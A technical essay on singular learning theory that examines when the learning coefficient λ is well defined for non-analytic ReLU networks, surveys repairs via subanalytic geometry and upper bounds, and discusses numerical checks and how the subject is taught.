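The usual way to show that K is analytic is to start from the loss on a single data point. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the average loss is analytic if the data lie in a compact set and the loss is analytic in the data and the parameters jointly. They cover the data with finitely many balls on which the power series converges, then exchange the sum and the average. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the single ReLU shows.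 If its inputs have density q, differentiating K three times gives

∂³K/∂b³ = −a² q(b)

So K is analytic in b wherever q is. The uniform density jumps at 1, and the third derivative of K jumps there from −a² to 0. For standard Gaussian inputs,

K = (a²/2) · [ (1 + b²) P(X > b) − b q(b) ]

which is analytic everywhere. The bracket is positive for every b, so K vanishes only at a = 0, and λ = 1/2 with m = 1. The dead region is gone, but only in the limit. At b = 5 the divergence is about 10⁻⁸a², so with |a| ≤ 1 the unit is as good as dead until n approaches 10⁸.

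Averaging does not remove the kink from the ratio for a single data point (x, y), which is

f = a² max(0, x − b)²/2 − a·y·max(0, x − b)

The slope of f in b jumps at b = x. The theory requires only that f be analytic as a function of w with values in L^s(q), but even this fails. The first derivative contains a step at x = b. Moving the step by δ changes it by 1 on a set of probability close to q(b)δ, so the root mean square change is of order √δ. Dividing by δ gives a quantity that grows without limit as δ → 0, so f has no second derivative in this sense. With Gaussian inputs, however, the quotient f/√K is still continuous, up to the sign of a, and ξ_n converges uniformly for b in a bounded interval.

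With uniform inputs and b < 1, K is a polynomial, but f/√K is unbounded as b approaches 1. The unit responds to a fraction 1 − b of the inputs, and on those f/√K is typically of order (1 − b)^(−1/2). For an input x, the largest value of f/√K over all b is of order (1 − x)^(−1/2), which has an infinite second moment. The argument for tightness therefore fails, and the Gaussian limit of ξ_n has no continuous extension to b = 1.

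The Gaussian calculation assumed an input weight of 1. If the weight can shrink, the flat function from the first example reappears. For the regression function max(0, vx − 1) with Gaussian inputs, the unit responds only when |x| exceeds 1/|v|, on one side. For small v

K ≈ |v|⁵ exp(−1/(2v²)) / √(2π)

K is zero only at v = 0, so no open set of parameters is dead, but λ is 0 and the free energy again grows like ½ log log n. K can therefore fail to be analytic even when the input density is analytic.

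| Mean or regression function | Analytic in the weights | K analytic | Largest value of \|f\|/√K has a finite second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·tanh(bx), bounded inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| a·max(0, x − b), Gaussian inputs, b bounded | no | yes | yes |
| a·max(0, x − b), uniform inputs, 0 ≤ b < 1 | no | yes | no |
| √2·exp(−1/(2w²)), no input | no | no | yes |
| max(0, vx − 1), Gaussian inputs | no | no | no |

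### Cutting the parameter space into pieces

The simplest fix is to divide the parameter set wherever the formula for K changes. The standard conditions, as Lau and colleagues restate them, already allow a parameter set defined by finitely many analytic inequalities. If the formula for K on each piece remains analytic slightly beyond the boundary, we can resolve K on each piece together with the functions that define the piece's boundary. The volumes of the pieces add up, so λ is the smallest of the pieces' values, and it is 0 if K vanishes on a whole piece.

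For the single ReLU with uniform inputs, the cuts are at b = 0 and b = 1. When b is negative, every input activates the unit, K = a²(1 − 3b + 3b²)/6 and λ = 1/2. The piece between the cuts gives λ = 1/3, and the piece with b > 1 gives λ = 0. The value 1/3 depends on the kink even if we fix a = 1, because an analytic divergence in one variable vanishes to an even order at an interior true parameter, so it can only give 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

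With H units of the form a_i·max(0, x − b_i) and uniform inputs, K has a separate polynomial for each ordering of the kinks b_i relative to one another and to the ends of the interval. This gives (H + 2)!/2 pieces, or about 240 million for ten units. Exchanging hidden units does not change the model, so up to this symmetry the ten-unit model has only 66 pieces.

Sometimes there is no need to cut, because Lin requires only that K lie between two positive multiples of a sum of squared analytic functions. K itself need not be analytic. Suppose that the true function is max(0, x − b_0) and the model is a·max(0, x − b), with Gaussian inputs. Then K is not analytic, because its third derivative in b jumps at b = b_0, where the two kinks meet. But near the true parameter K lies between two positive multiples of (a − 1)² + (b − b_0)², so λ = 1, as in a regular model.

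### Volumes of subanalytic sets

A more general fix is to study the volume directly, without resolving K. This approach uses globally subanalytic sets, which are the sets definable using arithmetic, inequalities, quantifiers and analytic functions restricted to closed boxes. A function is globally subanalytic if its graph is.

Comte, Lion and Rolin (2000), in *Nature log-analytique du volume des sous-analytiques*, proved that the volume of a slice of a subanalytic set, as a function of the slice's position, can be written in terms of subanalytic functions and their logarithms. Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions*, extended this to constructible functions, which are finite sums of products of subanalytic functions and logarithms of positive subanalytic functions. This class is closed under integration. Their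 proof divides the domain into cells on which the function is a sum of terms, each roughly a product of rational powers, whole-number powers of logarithms and a factor that never vanishes. This decomposition has the same role as normal crossing form in the analytic theory.

To apply the theorem, consider the set of pairs (w, ε) with K(w) < ε. If K is subanalytic and the prior is uniform on a box, V(ε) is the volume of a slice of this set, up to a constant. Near ε = 0, a subanalytic function of one variable is a rational power of ε times a convergent series in some root of ε. The leading term of V(ε) is therefore

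c · ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as in the analytic case, with λ rational. The theorem allows λ = 0, so it covers the dead ReLU. It excludes exp(−1/w²), because (log(1/ε))^(−1/2) contains a fractional power of a logarithm.

For a ReLU network of any depth, the mean squared difference from the true function is a subanalytic function of the weights if the inputs are uniform on a box and the true function is also a ReLU network. For fixed weights, the difference between the two networks is linear on each of finitely many polytopes. Integrating its square over these polytopes gives a function of the weights that is rational on each of finitely many pieces and is therefore subanalytic. This can fail for Gaussian inputs, for example with the network max(0, vx − 1).

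Other input densities can cause problems even if they are subanalytic. K is then constructible but may contain logarithms, and if it does, the region K < ε need not be subanalytic. Cluckers and Miller show how this can happen with an example in which the integrability of a constructible function depends on whether a point lies on the graph of a logarithm. Their theorem also gives no method for calculating λ, which still requires finding the pieces and resolving them.

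### Upper bounds for deep networks

An upper bound on λ is much easier to find than its exact value. By Jensen's inequality, the mean free energy is at most nS − log Z(n), where S is the entropy of the true distribution. Restricting Z(n) to a smaller set of parameters can only raise this bound, so we only need to find a set on which K is at most a constant times 1/n and measure its volume. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) does this for a deep ReLU network that is at least as deep and as wide as the true one.

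They copy the true network into part of the model and let each copied parameter vary by 1/√n. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so these errors remain of order 1/√n at the output, and K is of order 1/n. They give the surplus units negative weights and biases. Since the previous layer's outputs are never negative, these units always output zero, and their parameters can vary over a range that does not depend on n. In surplus layers, weights near the identity and positive biases keep the copied signals positive, so the ReLUs act linearly, and the last layer undoes the resulting linear map.

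Only the copied parameters contribute to the power of n, and each contributes 1/2. For inputs that are bounded or never negative, the coefficient is at most half the number of parameters in the true network:

λ_ReLU = ½ Σ H*_k (H*_(k−1) + 1), with k from 2 to N*

where H*_k is the width of the true network's layer k and N* is its number of layers, counting input and output. For example, suppose that the true network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, and the model has two hidden layers of 100 units. The model has 11,301 parameters, so d/2 is about 5,650, but the bound is only 30.5. The bound does not grow if we add further layers.

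We can lower the bound by using a symmetry. Multiplying a hidden unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Each of the five true hidden units therefore has one direction in which its parameters can vary freely, which reduces the bound to 28.

For general inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe add H*_3(H_2 − H*_2)/2, where H_2 is the width of the model's first hidden layer. Unbounded inputs can activate a surplus unit in that layer even if its bias is negative, so Nagayasu and Watanabe keep the unit's output weights within 1/√n of zero. (They describe this larger value as half the true parameter count, but that description fits the smaller value.) Gaussian inputs do not need the extra term. If we shrink a surplus unit's input weights to order 1/√(log n) and keep its bias negative, its mean squared output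 is at most of order 1/n. This adds a multiple of log log n, which does not affect the coefficient of log n.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the average free energy, without a matching lower bound. It bounds the prediction error by λ_ReLU/n only if that error has an asymptotic expansion.

### Exact values for three layers

Kurumadani, whose bounds require an analytic activation, credits Miki Aoyagi with finding the learning coefficients for ReLU networks. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), Aoyagi divides the input space into regions according to which hidden units are active, so that the network is linear on each region. Units that are dead at every parameter near the true one are discarded, and the rest are divided into groups. For a three-layer network, λ is the sum of one coefficient per group, each belonging to a linear network with an extra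 input for the bias. The multiplicity is 1 plus the sum of m_i − 1 over the groups, where m_i is the multiplicity of group i.

For the true network above, five units with different kinks form five groups. Each group contributes 11/2 and a free output bias adds 1/2, so the total is again 28.

The proof treats the regions as fixed, although they move when the weights change. The resulting error is negligible when each model unit matches its own true unit. If a kink moves by a small distance δ, the strip between its old and new positions contributes only about δ³ to K, which is small compared with the δ² from the rest of the inputs.

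The strip matters when two model units share one true unit. Let the true function be max(0, x − b_0) and the model a_1·max(0, x − b_1) + a_2·max(0, x − b_2), near a parameter with b_1 = b_2 = b_0 and a_1 = a_2 = 1/2. To the right of all the kinks, the model matches the truth if

a_1 + a_2 = 1 and a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = b_0

A triangular bump remains between the kinks, with height and width both of order |b_1 − b_2|. K is therefore comparable to |b_1 − b_2|³ plus the two squared errors in these equations, and the local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. If the two units form a single group, as the construction suggests, Aoyagi's formula gives 1. The global λ is still 1 if the parameter set allows one unit to be dead while the other reproduces the truth.

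The formula also fails at v = c = 0 for a unit a·max(0, vx + c) when the true function is zero. Every neighbourhood of this point contains parameters for which the unit is active, so the formula includes the unit, which contributes 1/2. But the local coefficient is 0, because every neighbourhood also contains an open set of negative v and c for which the unit is dead.

### Smooth substitutes

One can also replace the ReLU with an analytic function that resembles it. Common choices are softplus, log(1 + e^(τt))/τ, and SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−τt)), which both tend to the ReLU as τ grows. Muta and Imaizumi describe GELU as a widely used analytic alternative. It is t times the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With bounded inputs and a realizable truth, the ordinary theory applies to the new network. This does not imply that λ for the softplus or SiLU network tends to λ for the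 ReLU network as τ grows.

With softplus in place of the ReLU, the single-unit model is zero only when a = 0, so λ = 1/2 for every τ. In the ReLU limit, λ = 0, or 1/3 if we restrict b to values below 1. For two units that share a true unit, softplus lowers the coefficient instead of raising it. The bump between the kinks becomes smooth and K contains |b_1 − b_2|⁴ instead of |b_1 − b_2|³, so the local coefficient is 5/4 for every τ but 4/3 in the limit.

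Softplus differs from the ReLU by at most (log 2)/τ, so K converges uniformly as τ grows. But λ depends on the ratio of the two divergences near the zero set, which is infinite wherever the ReLU is dead and softplus is not. The exact λ of the smooth network may also be irrelevant in practice. At τ = 100 and b = 1.5, K is about 10⁻⁵⁰a², so one could not distinguish the smooth unit from a dead one with any realistic sample.

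### Experiments

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* tests small ReLU networks by sampling from the posterior at several temperatures. If the theory holds, the average of nL_n is a linear function of the temperature with slope λ. For networks with 4m + 1 parameters and m = 3, 4 and 5, the fitted slopes were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56, with R² between 0.98 and 0.99. If the only degeneracy were m free directions, λ would be much larger, at (3m + 1)/2, which is 5 for the smallest network. The estimates were close to those for SiLU networks, which suggests that the kinks made little difference at the sample sizes tested. However, a straight line over a limited range of temperatures does not prove that V(ε) follows a power law.

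Muta and Imaizumi proved that, for analytic losses, the rank r of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, and then tested this prediction. Their proof separates the quadratic directions from the rest, much as the elimination rule λ = r/2 + λ_χ does. Since λ_χ is never negative, that rule also gives r ≤ 2λ.

They compared GELU and ReLU networks with three inputs and one output. Each network had either one hidden layer of five or ten units, or five hidden layers with widths from 3 to 7. The true function was zero, and they examined five parameters that produce it. At these parameters, some units in the last hidden layer had zero input weights and the others had zero output weights. They estimated λ by sampling, using 1,024 Gaussian inputs and 2,500 steps per chain. For GELU, twice the estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. For ReLU, they report that the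 results do not clearly support the prediction.

This is weak evidence that the inequality fails for ReLU networks. If the average loss is twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian has rank r, then V(ε) is at most of order ε^(r/2), even if the loss is not analytic. This is because the loss curves upwards in r directions, which confines the parameters to a range of order √ε in each of them. A more serious problem than the lack of analyticity is that the Hessian may not exist. A unit whose input weights are all zero sits at its kink for every input, and four of the five test parameters contain such units. The estimates are also uncertain, since short chains can make λ look too small and the eigenvalues decay so gradually that the rank is unclear.

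### What the proof for random data still lacks

Part of the proof for random data does not need analyticity. In regression with Gaussian noise, bounded regression functions and a realizable truth, relatively finite variance holds because E[f²] is at most a constant times the mean squared difference between the true and model regression functions, which is 2K. By Jensen's inequality, a lower bound on V(ε) gives an upper bound on the mean free energy.

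A bound in the other direction is available if we raise the likelihood to a fixed power β between 0 and 1. Averaging over the data gives

E[ exp(−βnK_n(w)) ] ≤ exp(−c·nK(w))

for some c > 0 that depends on β. Integrating over the prior gives Z(cn) on the right. By Markov's inequality, the integral with actual data is then at most of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) with high probability. So for β < 1 the λ log n law holds whenever V(ε) has the usual form, whether or not K is analytic.

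At β = 1, which gives the ordinary marginal likelihood, the average on the left equals 1 for every w, so the bound provides no information. The standard proof instead factors f on the resolved space and shows that ξ_n converges there, including on the zero set. None of the repairs above supplies these two steps for ReLU networks in general. Without them, the lower bound on F_n, the distribution of its random term and the λ/n law for prediction remain unproved. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* says that the theory should extend to non-analytic models under suitable hypotheses.

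The single ReLU with b < 1 supports this expectation. Both steps fail for it, but a direct calculation still gives

F_n = nS_n + (1/3) log n + O_p(1)

The posterior concentrates where 1 − b is of order n^(−1/3). About n^(2/3) data points, or 100 at n = 1,000, then fall where the unit is active, which is enough for the central limit theorem to apply. The exponent differs from that of an analytic model only in its random term. In an analytic model the exponent is −t + √t·ξ(u), where ξ(u) does not depend on t. Here the noise also depends on t, because changing b changes which data points activate the unit.

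## How much algebraic geometry each kind of work requires

The calculation for the single ReLU used only a volume and the central limit theorem. Much other work with λ also needs little algebraic geometry.

| Task | What it requires | What one can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a reported λ | Volume scaling and logarithms | All algebraic geometry |
| Judging whether a theorem covers a model | Power series, second moments, the meaning of normal crossing form | Constructing a resolution |
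| Computing λ for a small new model | Ideals, charts, Jacobians, Newton polyhedra | Schemes, cohomology, the proof of Hironaka's theorem |
| Proving a law for a new class of models | Real analytic geometry, convergence of random functions | The proof of Hironaka's theorem, and usually schemes and cohomology |

### Interpreting a reported coefficient

If m = 1, multiplying the tolerated error ε by a factor s multiplies the volume V(ε) of nearly true parameters by s^λ. Equivalently, as Lau and colleagues put it, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerated error is halved. This number is 1 for a regular model with two parameters and 1/4 for K = w_1²w_2⁴.

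Singular points matter because λ describes the region around them, which has positive volume for every ε > 0. This answers an objection that the University of Amsterdam's workshop programme *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023) lists for discussion, namely that singular points have probability zero and computers round their numbers anyway.

For large networks, λ is estimated by sampling. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes the usual method, which draws parameters w with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−βnL_n(w)), where β = 1/log n. The average of nL_n then exceeds its minimum by about λ log n. The volume law shows why when the data have no noise. In that case the values t of K have a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−βnt), whose mean is λ/(βn), and multiplying by n gives λ/β = λ log n.

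This argument assumes m = 1. For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², where m = 2, the method gives 0.36 at n = 1,000 instead of 1/2, even with perfect sampling and no noise.

A reader also has to know whether the number is local or global, and whether it is λ, 2λ or the threshold of some other function. Levine adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and that its connection to gradient descent is an open problem. A solution with a smaller λ therefore gets more posterior weight for large n, but this does not prove that training is more likely to reach it.

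### What volumes alone cannot establish

One can define λ as the limit of log V(ε)/log ε, with no geometry at all. Volumes alone also give the bound λ ≤ d/2, the rule that equivalent functions have the same λ, and the upper bounds from boxes around a true parameter. But the definition assumes that the limit exists. For divergences that are continuous but not analytic, each part of the power law can fail, even with one parameter:

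- If K = |w|^π, then λ = 1/π, which is irrational.
- If K = w² log(1/|w|) near 0, then V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2) (log(1/ε))^(−1/2). The power of the logarithm is not a whole number.
- Suppose that K(w) < ε exactly when |w| < ε^s, where s = 1/2 + (1/4) sin(log log(1/ε)). The exponent swings between 1/4 and 3/4 for ever, so there is no λ.

No simulation would expose the third case, because one full swing multiplies log(1/ε) by e^(2π), or about 535.

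Resolution rules out all three when K is analytic, because it shows that λ is a ratio of whole numbers and that m is a count of coordinates. Lau and colleagues otherwise explain λ by volumes, but they mention in a footnote that its rationality is a deep fact following from Hironaka's theorem.

### Judging whether a theorem covers a model

The volume V(ε) does not account for noise in the data, so someone checking the free energy formula needs to know why normal crossing form is used. Without it, the noise may have no limit at the true parameters.

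One can often test the variance condition without geometry by computing E[f²]/K at parameters approaching the best one. In the product model, the ratio tends to 2. In Watanabe's counterexample with mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), it grows from about 200 at a = 0.1 to about 20,000 at a = 0.01.

To check the remaining conditions, the reader needs to know the difference between smooth and analytic functions and take some care with boundaries and priors, but doesn't need to find a resolution.

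In *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan*, a textbook on two of Watanabe's criteria for comparing models, Suzuki (2023) worries that most users skip the check and trust the advice to replace the classical criteria AIC and BIC with WAIC and WBIC whenever a model is not regular. Watanabe's theory does not cover every such model.

### Computing λ for a small new model

Fadinger-Held and Windisch (2026), in *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities*, show that a hand calculation needs little algebraic geometry. Their four rules are to ignore factors that do not vanish, change coordinates freely, take the minimum over all charts of a blow-up, and read the threshold of a monomial from its exponents. They define the blown-up space using projective space, but remark that what the space is hardly matters as long as one can write down the map in each chart.

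Other parts of a course in algebraic geometry are unnecessary. Schemes are spaces that record multiplicities, such as the difference between b = 0 and b² = 0, but the generators of the fibre ideal already record these. Cohomology measures the obstacles to combining local solutions into a global one, but λ is a minimum of local values, so finding it doesn't require combining local solutions. The proof of Hironaka's theorem is unnecessary because a finished calculation proves that the function has a resolution. The complex threshold is also important in the minimal model program, which classifies algebraic varieties, but no calculation of λ in a small statistical model depends on the program.

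Ideals, Jacobians and a complete list of charts are still essential. Many textbooks call a map a resolution as soon as the variety is smooth, but smoothness alone is not enough for computing λ.

Fadinger-Held and Windisch take their main example from school mathematics. A driver records distances x_1, ..., x_n and amounts of petrol y_1, ..., y_n. The correct average distance per litre is the total distance divided by the total petrol, but a student averages the ratios r_i = x_i/y_i instead. Fadinger-Held and Windisch study the threshold of the difference between these two averages at records where all the x_i are equal and all the y_i are equal. They solve n = 2 by hand and n = 3 and 4 with the computer algebra system Macaulay2. The computation was not feasible on their machine for n ≥ 5.

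A better choice of coordinates solves every case by hand. The difference is

(r_1 + ... + r_n)/n − (x_1 + ... + x_n)/(y_1 + ... + y_n) = −cov(r, y)/ȳ

where cov(r, y) is the covariance of the ratios and the amounts over the n records, and ȳ is the mean amount. With r_i in place of x_i, a linear change of coordinates turns the covariance into a multiple of

s_1t_1 + ... + s_(n−1)t_(n−1)

Blowing up the set where all the s_i and t_i are zero gives a surface with exponent 2 in the function and 2n − 3 in the Jacobian, so its ratio is n − 1. The remaining factor vanishes on a smooth surface with ratio 1. The threshold is therefore 1 for every n ≥ 2, with m = 2 for n = 2 and m = 1 for n ≥ 3.

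Fadinger-Held and Windisch also state m = 2 for n = 3 and 4, but this cannot be right, because the blown-up surface has ratio 2 or 3 in those cases. A volume calculation confirms the error. The region where |s·t| < ε has volume proportional to ε times the integral of 1/|s|, cut off where |s| is of order ε. The integral gives a logarithm when s is a single number, but stays finite when s has two or more coordinates.

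### Testing a hand calculation numerically

To test a computed λ, estimate V(ε) at two levels of ε and calculate

slope = log(V(ε_1)/V(ε_2)) / log(ε_1/ε_2)

For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², the area V(ε) of the region where K < ε is about 0.224 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.0316 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The slope of log V against log ε between these two points is about 0.43, although λ = 1/2. Dividing V by 4 to get a probability does not change the slope.

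The discrepancy comes from the logarithm that m = 2 adds. The slope of the curve at a given ε is exactly 1/2 − 1/(log(1/ε) + 2), which comes within 0.01 of 1/2 only at about ε = 10⁻⁴³, so using smaller values of ε is not practical. The correction is to divide V(ε) by (log(1/ε))^(m−1), using the m from the hand calculation, before computing the slope. For the product this gives 0.51.

Two levels are not enough to confirm both λ and m, as a comparison with the cusp K = (b² − a³)² shows:

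| Function and method | Slope from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Slope from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Product (λ = 1/2, m = 2), uncorrected | 0.425 | 0.445 |
| Product, divided by log(1/ε) | 0.513 | 0.507 |
| Cusp (λ = 5/12, m = 1), uncorrected | 0.397 | 0.404 |
| Cusp, wrongly divided by log(1/ε) | 0.485 | 0.466 |

Someone who had wrongly calculated λ = 1/2 and m = 2 for the cusp would get a corrected slope of 0.485 from the first two levels and might accept those values. They could find the mistake by adding the third level, where the corrected slope moves away from 1/2.

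With three levels, one can also estimate λ without the remaining bias. If m = 2, V(ε)/ε^λ is approximately a linear function of log(1/ε). For volumes V_1, V_2 and V_3 at levels that fall by a factor of 100 each time, x = 100^λ then satisfies

V_1 − 2V_2x + V_3x² = 0

and the larger root is the right one. For the product, the volumes 0.2242, 0.03163 and 0.004084 give x = 10, so λ = 1/2. If the volumes come from a million random draws, the standard error of λ is about 0.014. The same formula gives 0.44 for the cusp, which again contradicts the false value of 1/2.

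The test works only when λ is small. For λ = 5, V(10⁻⁴) is of order 10⁻²⁰, so random draws from the prior would almost never land in the region. Larger models need the tempered sampling that Levine describes.

### Proving a law for a new class of models

Proving a new free energy theorem requires Hironaka's theorem as a tool and enough real analytic geometry to apply it to a whole family of functions and to the boundary of the parameter set. It requires at least as much probability theory, because the proof must show that the noise converges as a random function on the resolved space.

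Watanabe's graduate course covers the foundations of algebraic geometry in two of its 14 classes, according to Institute of Science Tokyo's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2022). Two classes cover hyperfunctions (a kind of generalised function), two cover probability theory, and two cover probability on function spaces. The prerequisites are calculus, complex functions and probability, but not algebraic geometry.

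Some questions need more geometry. The theorem in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, for example, depends on a network's symmetries. Levine poses a problem of this kind about a network with one hidden layer and squared activations that adds numbers modulo an odd number p. Levine asks whether, in every exact solution with the smallest local λ, each hidden unit uses a single Fourier frequency. The first case, p = 5 with nine hidden units, has 135 parameters, which is too many for resolution software, so Levine suggests using the symmetries to classify the most singular solutions.

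### How to teach the subject

Introductory texts often leave out resolution. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* defines λ by a ratio of volumes and treats Hironaka's theorem as beyond its scope. Lau and colleagues move the theory to appendices so that readers with different backgrounds can choose how much to read. *Patterning* (2026), an applied paper on neural networks, also defines λ by volume and cites Watanabe's book for the theorem behind it. The argument for this approach is that these readers want to use λ, and they can understand what it measures from the volume definition.

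A second approach takes the resolution as given and teaches the integral that results. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, David Kewei Lin describes one asymptotic integral, of exp(−n·u^k) times a product of powers, as the theory's core interface with algebraic geometry. *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula* works through this integral with what its author calls the thoroughness of an experimental physics lecture. The author is confused about why the integral runs from 0 to 1 when the true parameter lies in the middle of the region. It has these limits because the full proof cuts each chart along its coordinate planes.

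*Singular Learning Theory Comprehensive − 1* criticizes the short introductions for skipping concepts that people need for research. Suzuki makes a similar criticism of a gentler book that Watanabe published in Japanese in 2012. It assumes no mathematical background, but Suzuki thinks it leaves the essence of the theory hard to grasp. Suzuki instead covers minimal algebraic geometry in a single chapter, on the grounds that the theory uses only a small part of the field.

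Suzuki's experience suggests that connecting algebraic geometry with Bayesian statistics may be as hard as learning either field. When Watanabe lectured on the method around 1999, Suzuki was already publishing on algebraic curves and felt confident in Bayesian statistics, but could not follow the talk at all.

Watanabe defends the demanding version. The syllabus warns repeatedly that the course is not an easy introduction. It also recounts that he worked in industry for eight years and came to think that supposedly practical knowledge was useless for building new theory, while modern mathematics helped. This argument is about training people to create theory, so it does not conflict with teaching users by volumes.

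The Amsterdam workshop combined the approaches. The first day covered the definition of λ by volumes, the statement of the resolution theorem, and how to use the theorem to obtain λ from the zeta function. Blow-up calculations and the details of the proofs came on the last day, under the heading "the fine print".

In October 2026, a Max Planck institute in Dresden hosted a workshop on singular learning theory. Its announcement, MPI-CBG's *Singular Learning Theory Days* (2026), lists introducing complex and algebraic geometers to learning coefficients among the workshop's three main goals. MPI-CBG's *Conference on singular learning theory*, the institute's report on the event, says that 45 participants came from eleven countries, and that geometers were invited because the learning coefficient λ is an invariant of singularities, so their tools can help compute it. The talks covered resolution,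 exact algorithms, Bernstein–Sato ideals, jet schemes and the fine-tuning of language models.

Exact coefficients are useful even to people who only use estimates, because those people can use them to check their samplers, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues did for two-parameter networks.
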